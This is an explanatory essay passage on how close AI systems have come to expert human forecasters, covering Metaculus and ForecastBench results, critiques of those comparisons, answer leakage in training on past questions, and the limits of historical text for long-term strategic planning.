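Forecasting is the part of a social world model that is easiest to measure, and AI systems have recently come close to expert human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Negative scores in the table mean that the professionals were more accurate:

| Season | AI team's average score per question |
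|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every AI system.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language model on the ForecastBench test. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

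Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute adjusts for this statistically but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. ForecastBench also gives entrants the current prediction-market price for some of its questions, so they can do well by staying close to it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price.

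Questions with known answers can serve as training data, with accuracy as a verifiable reward. Three entries from the company Torchcast led ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July. They combined commercial models with ones the company trained itself, so their lead doesn't show how much the training helped.

When a model is trained on past questions, the answers may already be in its training text or online. Training would then reinforce recalling or looking up answers instead of forecasting. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus says that because of such leaks, it distrusts several claims that AI systems beat the best human forecasters on old questions. In one of these studies, the AI system had an error of 0.0934 on 177 questions, compared with 0.0952 for a crowd of people. Before a statistical adjustment, the system's error was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's.

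If developers could keep later information from leaking to the model, they could use old questions to get feedback much sooner. A model trained only on text from before 2015 could forecast events in 2018, and developers could score the forecasts immediately. But there is only one history to draw questions from, and a single war or recession can affect hundreds of them at once, so their outcomes aren't independent.

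Planning also requires forecasts of what would happen under each possible action, which these tests seldom score. Forecasters might predict whether a rival will cut its prices by June. A firm deciding whether to cut its own prices needs to predict how the rival would respond to each choice. The firm can make only one choice, so it can never check both predictions.

### Is reading about strategy enough?

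The forecasting results are good evidence that pretraining, together with current news, gives AI systems a lot of usable knowledge about how people and institutions behave. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had doubted that language models could compete with skilled people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he now thinks they are close. However, he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

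That knowledge is probably enough to propose sensible plans and predict their first few steps, but it is less likely to be enough to rank plans that take years. Histories describe the strategies people chose much more fully than the ones they rejected, and seldom establish which decision caused a success. Knowing the history can also mislead a planner, as when the model playing Napoleon's France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

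Some of the most important facts are also not written down anywhere. The outcome of the accounting firm's price cut may depend on how long one rival's owners are willing to lose money, and they may not have decided yet.
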